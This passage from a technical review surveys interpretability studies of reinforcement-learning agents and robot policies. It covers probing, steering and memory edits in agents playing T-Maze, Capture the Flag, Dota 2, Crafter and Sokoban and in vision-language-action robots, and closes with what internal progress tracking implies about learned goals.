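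Allchin's probes look for one chosen variable. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) instead measured how much information a network's hidden state carries about everything the agent could know of its situation. In one of their tasks, the T-Maze, a signal at the start of a corridor shows whether a treasure is up or down from the junction at the far end. The agent has to remember the signal until it reaches the junction.

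Five kinds of recurrent network were trained to predict future reward for each action, and the agent took the action with the highest prediction. As training went on, the hidden states carried more information about the agent's position and the treasure's location, and returns rose. With a corridor of length 50, the correlation between this information and return was 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of information reached the maximum return, and the best networks had about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67.

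Most of this information concerns position. There are 51 positions and two treasure locations, so a network could have 5.67 bits from position alone, without remembering the signal. The agents' success at the junction is better evidence that they remembered it. They probably learned their position too, because later rewards count for less, so predicting the reward requires knowing how far away the treasure is. Training an agent to predict reward can therefore teach it more than it needs to choose actions.

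Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that changed at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden states lost information about these variables and gained information about the maze. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy. With four irrelevant variables, however, the hidden states still carried more information about them than about the maze, because they varied so much.

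These results fit well with Allchin's. The T-Maze requires the agent to set one bit and hold it, which PPO also learned to do in Allchin's version. The information measure is more lenient than a linear probe because it counts information in any form. Most of the measurements come from the agents' own episodes, although the information measured on random play also increased during training.

A network can predict reward well with a less faithful record of the state. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs to predict when a reward would follow a smell, a task taken from earlier experiments with mice. In one version, 10 per cent of the rewards never came, so the network had to account for the chance that the trial was already over. The ideal solution assigns a probability to each of 25 hidden states.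 A linear read-out of networks with 50 units explained 41 per cent of the variation in these probabilities before training and 67 per cent after.

Smaller networks could predict reward about as well while representing the probabilities less accurately. Even some untrained networks predicted reward well once Hennig and colleagues had fitted the output weights. So good reward prediction is weaker evidence that a network represents the hidden state than it might seem, at least in tasks this simple.

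### When the reward does not require the memory

Recurrent agents failed on three tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues used to test learned reward machines. In the cookie task from the first section, a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. In another task, a sign shows which symbol the agent should visit and sometimes in which room. In the third, the agent has to find two keys and open two doors to reach coffee. A hallway joins the rooms and looks the same whatever the agent has seen before.

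The researchers trained LSTM agents with three standard algorithms, running each at least 30 times per task. Even the best results were only somewhat better than random play. Agents that received the state of a learned reward machine as an extra input reached the best possible return on the cookie task and came close on the symbol task.

The LSTM agents had the same event detectors, so the detectors do not explain the difference. But the method that learned the reward machines used more than reward. It searched for a machine whose state narrows down which events can come next. Reward could not guide this search, because a machine with no useful memory already reproduces the cookie task's reward. These results show that predicting events can give an agent a memory that several algorithms failed to learn from reward.

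In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) trained a network structured like an automaton to predict the rewards in recorded episodes, without ready-made event detectors, and gave the network's state to the agent. On simple navigation tasks, this generally worked better than an ordinary recurrent network, most clearly when the agent had to avoid certain objects. Breaking this rule brings an immediate penalty, so the reward gives frequent information about the automaton's state. The study was small, with five runs per task, and assumed the number of event types was known.

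*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* distinguishes between how often an agent is rewarded and what the reward depends on. In one task, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) had agents watch ten symbols and repeat them in reverse. Some agents received a share of the reward after each correct symbol, and others received the same total at the end. An LSTM repeated the whole sequence correctly 91 per cent of the time in both cases, and a GRU did so 91 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. Rewarding agents more often made almost no difference, because both rewards depended on remembering the same symbols.

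In another task, MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. Each wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can find it by trial and error if it remembers its earlier attempts. The table gives success rates for a reward given only at the goal and for three changes to it. The first rewards progress along the path. The second gives a small reward for returning to familiar cells. The third keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for observations that are new in that episode.

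| Network | Goal only | Pay for progress | Pay for returning | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Rewarding progress helped every network with memory, but rewarding returns to familiar cells made all of them perform worse than they did with no extra reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues matched how often the two rewards came but not their size, giving 0.1 for each step of progress and less than 0.001 for each return to a familiar cell. The difference in size may explain part of the gap between the two columns, but not why rewarding returns to familiar cells did harm.

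They explain the pattern with reward machines. A machine with a single state reproduces the original reward in MysteryPath, since it only has to give a reward when the agent reaches the goal. It needs no record of the path, although the agent has to remember it. A reward for progress along the path, by contrast, depends on the information the agent has to remember.

Even when the reward depends on remembering a piece of information, an agent can fail to learn to remember it if it never comes across that information. In a third task, the agent has to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching one at a junction. With a narrow field of view, the LSTM agents stayed at the chance rate of 50 per cent. The novelty bonus raised their success rate to 98 per cent, while agents without memory stayed at 50 per cent with the same bonus. The LSTM agents must have remembered the object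 to do this well, although the researchers measured only their behaviour, not their hidden states.

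## Subgoals and plans decoded from game-playing agents

The automata in Allchin's tasks define exactly what an agent has to remember. Most video games have no such definition, and researchers who probe game-playing agents have usually looked for what the agent is about to do. This is a forecast, or information about what will happen, such as whether the agent will reach the office soon. A record is information about what has already happened, such as whether the agent has picked up the coffee.

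A record of what an agent has done and a forecast of what it will do next often go together. An agent with coffee is normally on its way to the office, so a probe for "office next" succeeds whenever the agent is carrying coffee. But the forecast needs no memory if the cup is visible in the agent's hands. The record and the forecast can also differ, as when an agent carrying coffee stops on the way to recharge its battery and its next destination is the charger.

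A successful forecast probe is therefore evidence about the agent's future behaviour, not its memory, and it has to predict better than a forecast made from the current observation. It also doesn't show how the network arrived at the forecast. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that an action that suits the future can come from stored values or habits as well as from a model of what each action leads to. A network can also store predictions of which situations usually follow the present one. An agent that has always walked from the coffee machine to the office could hold that association without working out a route.

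### Facts about the game in Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to take the other's flag and carry it back to their own base. A team can score only while its own flag is at home, so the right action depends on where both flags are. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play this game on maps that changed from match to match (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). The agents received only their own screen image and the game's points. They had a recurrent network and an external memory. After about 450,000 games, they won more often than strong human players.

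The researchers then wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the recurrent state and tested it on games not used in training. The score was the chance that the probe ranked a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 per cent for the best agent and 70 per cent for an agent from simpler self-play.

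Some single neurons also responded to facts about the game. One was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if a threshold on its activity correctly identified such a fact more than 97 per cent of the time over 100 games. The best agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. The 97 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the more common answer would be right.

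These probes mostly tested knowledge of the present. At 15 observations a second, 20 frames cover at most 1.3 seconds. The game also displays the status of the flags on the screen, so an agent can look instead of remembering. Jaderberg and colleagues traced which parts of the image affected one neuron that responded when an opponent held the flag. Once the flag was back at its base, the neuron was sensitive to the on-screen display. They compared their agents with an untrained one but did not intervene on the neurons.

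The external memory gives better evidence that the agents remembered something. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases, it mainly retrieved memories stored at those entrances. But this is memory of the map, which stays the same throughout a match, not of the match's current stage.

### Future objectives in Dota 2

OpenAI Five was a team of five recurrent networks that played the video game Dota 2 at professional level. Games last about 40 minutes, and a team wins by destroying buildings on the way to the enemy's base. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) tested whether the networks' hidden states contained information about objectives the team would reach much later. They trained small neural networks, which they call hidden state decoders, to predict milestones such as the destruction of a tower.

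The label for a milestone rises as the event approaches:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}.$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the milestone happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, so an event $T$ steps away has a label of $\gamma^T$. The agents took about 7.5 steps a second, so a tower's fall has a label of about 0.78 when it is 30 seconds away and about 0.47 when it is 90 seconds away. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, too short to contain many of these events. At the end of each slice, the decoder's own prediction stood in for the missing future, as estimates of future reward do in reinforcement learning.

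On 1,000 test games, decoders trained on later versions of OpenAI Five predicted the agents' objectives better and earlier than those trained on early versions. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agents planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, a decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was ready to attack. In another match, the decoder stopped predicting an attack when an enemy arrived to defend the tower.

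This is evidence that the agent's hidden states contain a forecast, but hardly evidence that they contain a plan. Raiman and colleagues report no baseline trained on the observation alone. If five characters are walking towards a weakly defended tower, their positions may be enough to predict an attack, and a flexible decoder can learn that connection itself. The decoders also predicted when the enemy would destroy the team's own buildings, and those predictions kept improving until the end of training. An agent does not plan its opponent's attacks, so a hidden state can contain information about a future event that the agent does not intend. The paper also reports no intervention on the hidden states.

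### The next achievement in Crafter

*Crafter* is a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. To make a wooden pickaxe, for instance, the player must collect wood and place a table. The agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with PPO, then trained a linear probe to predict the next achievement.

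The probe predicted the next achievement correctly 44.9 per cent of the time, and the median probability it gave the correct achievement was only 0.240. Picking an achievement at random would be right 4.5 per cent of the time. Some achievements are more likely to come next than others, so always guessing the most common one would be right more often than that, but Moon and colleagues do not report how often.

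The probed network had no recurrence and processed one image at a time, so it could not have kept a record of the player's progress. Each image includes the player's inventory, which shows the tools and materials collected so far. The inventory therefore shows much of the player's progress, though not every achievement changes it permanently.

The result is also weak evidence that the agent forecasts its own behaviour. The test episodes came from a different, more skilled agent, so the probe predicted what that agent would achieve next. A network could support this prediction by recognizing a table and some wood, whatever its own policy would do.

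Moon and colleagues then added a training objective that made the network's representation of each moment resemble its representation of the next achievement. The probe's accuracy rose to 73.6 per cent and its median confidence to 0.752. They also trained the network to represent the same achievement similarly across episodes, and gave the policy a representation of the latest achievement as a simple memory.

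| Training | Game score |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 15.6 |
| With prediction of the next achievement | 19.0 |
| With matching across episodes as well | 20.4 |
| With the latest achievement as memory as well | 21.8 |

Only the last change gives the agent a record of the past. Scores were 1.4 points higher with it, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.4 to 1.8 points. Learning to forecast achievements clearly helped the agent, while the benefit of the record is less certain.

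### Plans on a Sokoban board

The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban provides much stronger evidence that an agent can hold a forecast and use it. The player must push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push, for example into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward over 250 million steps, with no built-in model of how boxes move.

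The agent's network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board, so its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts at each square:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, in which direction it will move when it next does.
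- *Box push direction*: whether a box will leave this square and, if so, in which direction the agent will next push one off it.

Each concept has five labels: up, down, left, right and never. The labels describe the rest of the episode, so the researchers could assign them only after it had ended. Once the agent has pushed the last box off a square, that square is labeled "never", just like a square that no box ever crosses. The probes therefore test for predictions about the rest of the episode, not for a record of past pushes.

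Each linear probe had 160 weights and received only the agent's 32 activations at one square. Most squares have the label "never", so the researchers averaged the scores for the five labels to make rare labels count as much as common ones. These probes did far better than baseline probes that received the raw observation of the same square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares improved the baseline considerably but hardly improved the probes on the agent's activations. This suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

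The baseline rules out the possibility that the probe simply inferred the route from nearby walls and boxes. But it cannot show that the forecast depends on memory, because a large enough network could compute the same forecast from the whole board.

The decoded arrows usually form routes across the board from boxes to targets. These routes tend to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at the same time. In some levels, the arrows first marked a short, blocked route and then switched to a longer one. In others, they changed which box went to which target. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the agent evaluating and revising its plan.

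Those examples were selected as illustrations, but a test on 1,000 episodes supports the same conclusion. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The decoded forecast matched the agent's later behaviour better as the passes went on. The board did not change during these steps, so the improvement must have come from further computation. Among versions of the agent from earlier in training, those with more accurate forecasts also solved more additional puzzles when given such pauses.

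### Steering the agent with an edited plan

To test whether the agent uses the forecast, Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels, in which each level has a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short route. The routes are for the agent itself in one set and for a box in the other. Each set has 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

The edit adds the probe's direction for a chosen label to the activations at a square. The researchers added the "never" label along the short route at every step, and an arrow label at the start of the long route until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The control used random directions of similar length.

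| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates of the random edits had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of random directions, but the probe directions worked much more often in nearly every case. The comparison is weakest for the box's route in the first layer.

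These edits did more than insert the next move, because the researchers marked only the start of the long route and the network had to fill in the rest. In the published examples, the decoded plan changed to the long route before the agent had completed that route. This meets the methods section's standard for showing that an agent uses a variable, but the variable here is a plan for the future.

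### How the network builds the plan

The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism by examining another Sokoban agent with the same type of network. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the activity at a square shows which way the agent or a box will move from there. One can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

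The network starts routes at the boxes and targets. Its learned weights then extend each route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, with a bias towards continuing straight ahead. Walls produce negative activity. If a route runs into a wall, the negative activity spreads back along it and weakens it, which lets an alternative grow. When two routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

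Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the network. In one level, they changed the activity at certain wall squares from negative to positive, and the resulting plan ran through the wall. Cutting the connections between two competing directions left both routes active. A 40 per cent increase in the weights that extend routes let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

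They also edited the path channels to make the agent take a different move. Edits to the channels for box movement succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits along a probe's direction. For agent movement, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network can also keep future moves in order. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other, a short-term channel holds the next push and a long-term channel holds the later one. Once the agent has made the first push, the second moves into the short-term channel. This resembles a task with stages, except that both stages lie in the future when the network stores them.

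The main findings of Taufeeque and colleagues held in four other networks trained from different starting weights. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the research question of Bush and colleagues and a trained Sokoban network, but no access to the paper or the web. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. It did best on the probing results and missed the bidirectional search. The replication is only partly independent, because Chung is an author of both papers and the language models may have been trained on the 2025 paper.

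### What the network carries between moves

The Sokoban network carries information from one move to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The network therefore mainly needs to keep its unfinished plan.

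Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, found that carrying a state over between moves helped Sokoban agents even though the board is always visible. They trained new agents with and without a carried state, giving both kinds about the same amount of computation per move. With the smallest budget, the best agent with a carried state had four layers and earned more reward than the best agent without one, which had eight. Agents with a carried state also did better at both larger budgets.

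The probes suggest a reason. At the start of an episode, a four-layer recurrent agent had a more complete plan than a two-layer one. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, apparently by spreading its planning across them, and performed almost as well. Anokhin and colleagues therefore distinguish using recurrence to refine a computation from using it to remember hidden facts. An agent that does better with recurrence may need more time to compute rather than a record of what it has done.

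Plans are unusually easy to decode from these networks because their activations have the same layout as the board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to decode upcoming moves from GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, in a navigation task with four possible moves. A small neural probe identified the next move 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned in text. The highest accuracy for the next five moves in order was 7.3 per cent, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. A larger probe did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the probes were not solving the navigation task themselves.

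### Why Sokoban needs no record of the past

The Sokoban agent sees the whole board before every move, including which boxes are already on targets. If two histories end with the same board, the remaining puzzle is the same, so they belong to the same state under the Myhill–Nerode criterion. Because the agent can see the board, a memory with a single state is enough. The agent may benefit from keeping its unfinished plan, but it does not need to remember which boxes it has placed.

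After each move, a recurrent network playing Sokoban receives an image with the agent, and perhaps a box, in a new position. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this input cancels the activity for the move just made, so the network deletes each step of the plan as the agent carries it out. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that has no recurrent network and so cannot carry a record between moves.

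In the coffee task, a shrinking plan could serve as the task state. The remaining plan is "coffee machine, then office" at the start, "office" after the pick-up, and empty after the delivery. These three plans match the three states of the reward machine one to one, so an agent that carried its remaining plan from step to step would need no separate record of having the coffee.

The Sokoban mechanism would probably not be enough for this, because it keeps starting new routes from the visible boxes and targets. If the coffee machine looked the same after the pick-up, a similar network would keep adding it back to the plan unless something in its activations prevented this. Sokoban doesn't test whether a network can keep a finished subgoal out of its plan in this way, because a box on its target looks different from one that isn't.

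A small change to the game would test whether the agent stores its progress separately from its plan. Suppose the agent has to step on a switch before it places the last box, and the switch looks the same before and after, so the board doesn't show whether the agent has used it. An experimenter could wait until the agent has used the switch, erase the decoded plan and see what plan replaces it. If the new plan leads to the last box, the network also stores a record of progress elsewhere in its activations. If the new plan leads back to the switch, the erased plan was probably the agent's only record.

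## Progress signals in robot policies

The Sokoban agent did not need to record its progress because the board always showed it, and the same is true of many robot tasks. Much current work on robot control uses vision-language-action policies (VLAs), which start from a model trained on images and text and then learn to imitate demonstrations.

At each decision, a VLA receives the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. It outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the next decision. Standard training, as *μVLA* (2026) describes it, treats each moment of a demonstration as a separate example, so the policy learns to act without carrying anything over from earlier moments. Some VLAs also receive a history, either as past images or as a memory that the network updates itself.

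### A progress probe for π0.5

π0.5 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that sees only the current moment. It has an image encoder, a language model with 18 layers and a smaller network that produces the movements. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied a version fine-tuned on ten simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each. They averaged the activations in a layer over all its tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the share of the episode still to come:

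$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}.$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the episode length. This number falls steadily from 1 to 0 in every demonstration, so nobody has to label the stages by hand.

The table shows how this signal did on the three grades from the first section.

| Grade | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly decodable | Can a probe predict progress on similar episodes? | Yes, with R² = 0.95 in layer 0 |
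| Strongly decodable | Does the probe respond when the instruction names another object? | Not in layer 0; a retrained probe in layer 10 does, with R² = 0.33 |
| Steerable | Does an edit along the probe's direction change the movements as predicted? | No |

An R² of 0.95 means that the probe accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in remaining time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse, even when the probes were large neural networks. On unfamiliar episodes of one task, a linear probe on the raw observations failed completely, while a probe on π0.5's activations reached an R² of 0.81.

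The signal therefore depends on learned features, but a network can learn many of them without controlling a robot. The follow-up *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the image-and-text model it is built on. Probes reached an R² of 0.83 on π0.5 and 0.69 on PaliGemma. Training on robot data improved the signal, but a good description of the scene already contains most of it.

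### Changing the instruction and editing the signal

If the instruction changes to ask for an apple when the arm is about to put a pear on a plate, the robot has made almost no progress on its new task. But the layer-0 probe gave nearly the same curve under both instructions, which suggests that it used only the images. This is unsurprising so early in the network, where the words and images have barely interacted.

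Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a new probe on layer 10, adding examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as zero progress. This probe stayed near "not started" when the instruction named the wrong object and fell normally when it named the right one. They count this as strong decodability, although their definition requires a probe that handles the change without retraining. Because all the swapped examples had the same label, the probe could also succeed by detecting a mismatch between the instruction and what the arm was doing. The result shows that layer 10 combines the instruction with the scene, but not that it tracks progress on the new task.

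To test steering, they shifted the layer-0 activations $z$ along the probe's weights $w$:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

This changes the probe's output by exactly $\Delta$, which they chose to move the decoded progress forward by a fifth of an episode. Probes in later layers showed no change, and the policy's movements were not close to those in the demonstration a fifth of an episode later.

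This negative result is narrow because it comes from five demonstrations and one size of edit in one layer. The test was also demanding, because the right movement later in the episode depends on where the arm and the objects are by then, and the images still showed their current positions. A policy could fail this test and still use a progress variable, for example to decide when to open its gripper.

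The policy's behaviour is a separate reason to doubt that decodable information controls it. When the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, the arm reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four policies, including π0.5. In simulation, the policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13 per cent. Linear probes could still recover the new object from the activations of the policies that were probed.

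### Stalled progress as a failure alarm

A signal that does not steer the robot can still help to monitor it. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the decoded progress $\hat{\tau}_t$ with the progress expected at that time, given the average length $\bar{T}$ of a successful episode:

$$V_t = \hat{\tau}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\right).$$

If successful episodes take 100 steps on average, the robot should have 0.4 of the task left at step 60. If it has dropped the pear and the probe gives 0.7, then $V_t = 0.3$. The alarm goes off when $V_t$ exceeds a threshold.

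The researchers first used the alarm to detect disturbed camera images, such as blurred or partly blacked-out ones. Given one disturbed and one undisturbed episode, the alarm gave the disturbed one a higher score 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The better of two detectors trained on other kinds of disturbance did so 89% of the time.

In the follow-up, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on actual failures. It scored 0.91 at separating failed from successful episodes in simulation. At separating individual moments, it scored 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on a real arm. It did worst when a robot spilled coffee beans, scoring 0.26, perhaps because a spill changes little of the image. However, probes trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same task, so results for single tasks are unstable.

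Some of the alarm's success may come from the elapsed time in its formula. Even if the probe always gave the same value, the maximum score would be higher in longer episodes, and failed episodes may run longer. Neither study compares the alarm with one based on elapsed time alone.

The probe measures how far along the task looks from the current scene. Although its training labels were times, the decoded progress does not measure elapsed time, since it stopped advancing when the researchers blurred the images partway through an episode. It also cannot reflect a memory of earlier events, because π0.5 receives only the current images, joint positions and instruction. Two moments with identical inputs therefore produce the same activations and the same decoded progress, whatever happened before.

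### Two pours that look the same

A robot that has to pour wine into a mug twice needs more than this, because the scene may look the same after each pour. In *ActMem*, Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a VLA that also receives up to the last 126 seconds of video, at one frame per second. The policy first puts the current step into words, such as "pour the wine into the mug". The activations behind those words then serve as memory for the part of the network that produces the movements.

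The researchers took 100 demonstrations of the two-pour task and compared the average activations at the end of the first pour with those at the end of the second. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.99 for visual features computed without the history, but only 0.22 for the memory. The memory similarity was still 0.25 when they forced the policy to use the same words after both pours, so the wording does not explain the difference.

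This is good evidence that the memory distinguishes the two moments, but weaker evidence that it holds a count. The second pour always comes later, and each video frame carries a timestamp, so the memory could differ because of elapsed time. Testing a robot that waits before its first pour would help separate the two explanations. The training data also labeled the current step, and for some tasks the labels included the count, as in "pull a tissue second time". The policy therefore did not have to discover counting from the movements alone.

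The history helped the policy act. Across 26 simulated tasks, a version with the full history completed 52.3 per cent of episodes, while one with only the last ten seconds completed 31.2 per cent and one without history 17.7 per cent. A version that kept the history but passed on only the words, without the activations behind them, completed 40.4 per cent. Each version was trained separately, so the comparison shows that training with the memory helps, but it doesn't show what happens if someone changes the count inside a trained policy.

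### Disturbing a recurrent memory

*μVLA* edited the memory of a trained policy. It added 64 memory tokens to an existing VLA, which the network updates at every step and reads at the next. On five training tasks, the model with memory averaged a success rate of 84 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a version without memory trained on the same data in the same order.

In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube, waits in front of an empty table and then has to touch the one of five cubes that has the same colour. The robot's memory changed sharply when the first cube disappeared and again when the five cubes appeared. In another task, the robot pushes a cube onto a target and has to bring it back when the target changes colour. The memory changed sharply as the robot began to bring the cube back.

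These jumps line up with both the stages of the task and visible changes in the scene. Any network that updates its memory from the image might show a jump when the image changes. The plots come from one successful episode per task and do not show whether the memory after the jump represents the new stage.

The interventions are more informative. Replacing the memory with random noise at every step cut success on the colour task from 94 to 9 per cent, the same rate as the version without memory. On the return task, noise cut success from 99 to 21 per cent, but the version without memory achieved 87 per cent, so the noise must have done more than remove information. It probably gave the network values unlike any in its training, which disrupted its movements as well.

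Freezing the memory after the first step is a gentler edit, because the network produced those values itself. On the colour task, where the cube is visible from the start, the policy still succeeded 36 per cent of the time. On a task where it had to intercept a rolling ball, success fell to 7 per cent, from 47 per cent when the memory updated normally. The version without memory succeeded 39 per cent of the time. The policy evidently relies on its memory being up to date.

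Neither edit replaces one task state with another, as copying in the memory from an episode with a different cube would.

The memory was also short. The policy was trained on the colour task with phases of up to five steps, and its recall fell by about three quarters when phases lasted 20 steps. It almost never succeeded at rotating a peg by a given angle, which requires tracking how far the peg has turned. None of its training tasks involved this, so the failure does not show that a policy with this kind of memory could not learn to do it.

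### What counting adds

A counting task can be modeled as a very simple automaton, with one state for each completed repetition. In *ReCAT*, Vanjani, Hatab and colleagues (2026) had a robot put two scoops of soil into a pot and then plant a flower. The shovel over the pot looks similar after each scoop, but the robot has to scoop again after the first and put down the shovel after the second.

Policies without memory do badly on counting tasks. In the benchmark that Dong and colleagues used, π0.5 completed 14.3 per cent of the counting episodes, while their own policy completed 75.1 per cent. π0.5 still completed 50.9 per cent of the stages within episodes, so a score that gives partial credit understates how often it fails the whole task. On another set of counting tasks, *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 28.8 per cent for π0.5 and 70.8 per cent for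 a policy with its new memory. A different memory method reached only 22.5 per cent, so adding memory does not guarantee that a policy will learn to count.

The kind of memory may matter too. Suppose each scoop writes a 1 into the same place in a recurrent memory. A memory that adds new entries to old ones holds 1 after the first scoop and 2 after the second, while one that overwrites old entries holds 1 both times. Vanjani and colleagues found that additive memories did best on counting and timing, while an overwriting one did best when the robot had to return a sponge to its original place. This pattern is tentative because they trained each policy only once and tested it 20 times per task. Their network also had access to earlier moments through an attention layer, so it did not have to keep the count in the recurrent memory.

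Success at counting does not rule out a clock. In the soil task, a scoop took 125 frames on average, with a spread of 24. If the durations vary independently and follow a bell curve, a clock started at the first scoop could tell the end of the first from the end of the second about 98 per cent of the time. (In another of their tasks, the robot has to wait about 30 seconds before adding a pepper to a pot, so there elapsed time is the task state and not a proxy for it.)

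A better counting task separates the count from everything that normally correlates with it. In *KeyMemVLA* (2026), blocks of several colours arrive one after another, and the robot moves each to an output conveyor, where they disappear. It has to press a button after moving a set number of blocks of one colour, between two and five. Neither the total number of blocks moved nor the current scene shows when to press. *FM-VLA* (2026) uses a button that barely moves when pressed, so the robot has to count presses from the forces measured at its wrist.

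A smooth progress curve can look almost perfect without containing the count. Imagine a task with ten stages of equal length, of which only two look alike, the first and second pour, one right after the other. A policy without memory cannot tell them apart, so the best its probe can do is to give the average of the two correct values. Its estimate is then wrong by 0.05 during the two pours and can be exact the rest of the time. The average squared error is $0.2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0005$, while the variance of $\tau$ is $1/12$, so

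$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.0005}{1/12} = 0.994.$$

The same probe would do no better than chance at distinguishing whether the robot has poured once or twice, which is the only information the robot needs to decide whether to pour again.

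## What internal progress tracking implies about learned goals

Suppose an agent on the coffee task passes every test described so far. A probe reads "carrying" from its hidden state, the variable changes with the reward machine's state, and editing it sends the agent to the office instead of the coffee machine. These results alone would not show that the agent has learned the goal that the reward machine defines. An agent's goal here means the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about, including in situations unlike those in training.

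### From memory to a goal

The agent sometimes goes from the same cell to the coffee machine and sometimes to the office, so no fixed destination explains its behaviour. The internal variable determines which one it heads for. Its goal is therefore best described as a reward machine whose states are the values of that variable.

The premises are hard to dispute for such an agent, but the conclusion has at least three rivals.

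The variable may just be knowledge about the world. Whether the agent is holding coffee is a fact about the world that its observation leaves out. Once we add this fact to the state, a reward for arriving at the office with coffee is Markovian, and the agent needs memory only because it can't observe whether it has the coffee. Even a goal that depends on the past can be rewritten this way. For example, the reward for the first time a goal becomes true needed only one extra bit of state.

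*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks have no Markovian reward, where a task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Because the proof assumes a fixed description of the state, it doesn't show that an agent with a memory has a non-Markovian goal.

Second, the agent's goal might depend on a proxy. The variable might register that some time has passed, and the goal might be to reach the office after the first step.

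The agent may instead have no goal in either stage, only a habit for each. It would then go left from cell (4,6) in one stage and down in the other because those moves led to reward. An experimenter can test for this by blocking the usual route. An agent heading for the office will look for another way, while one acting from habit will keep trying the old move.

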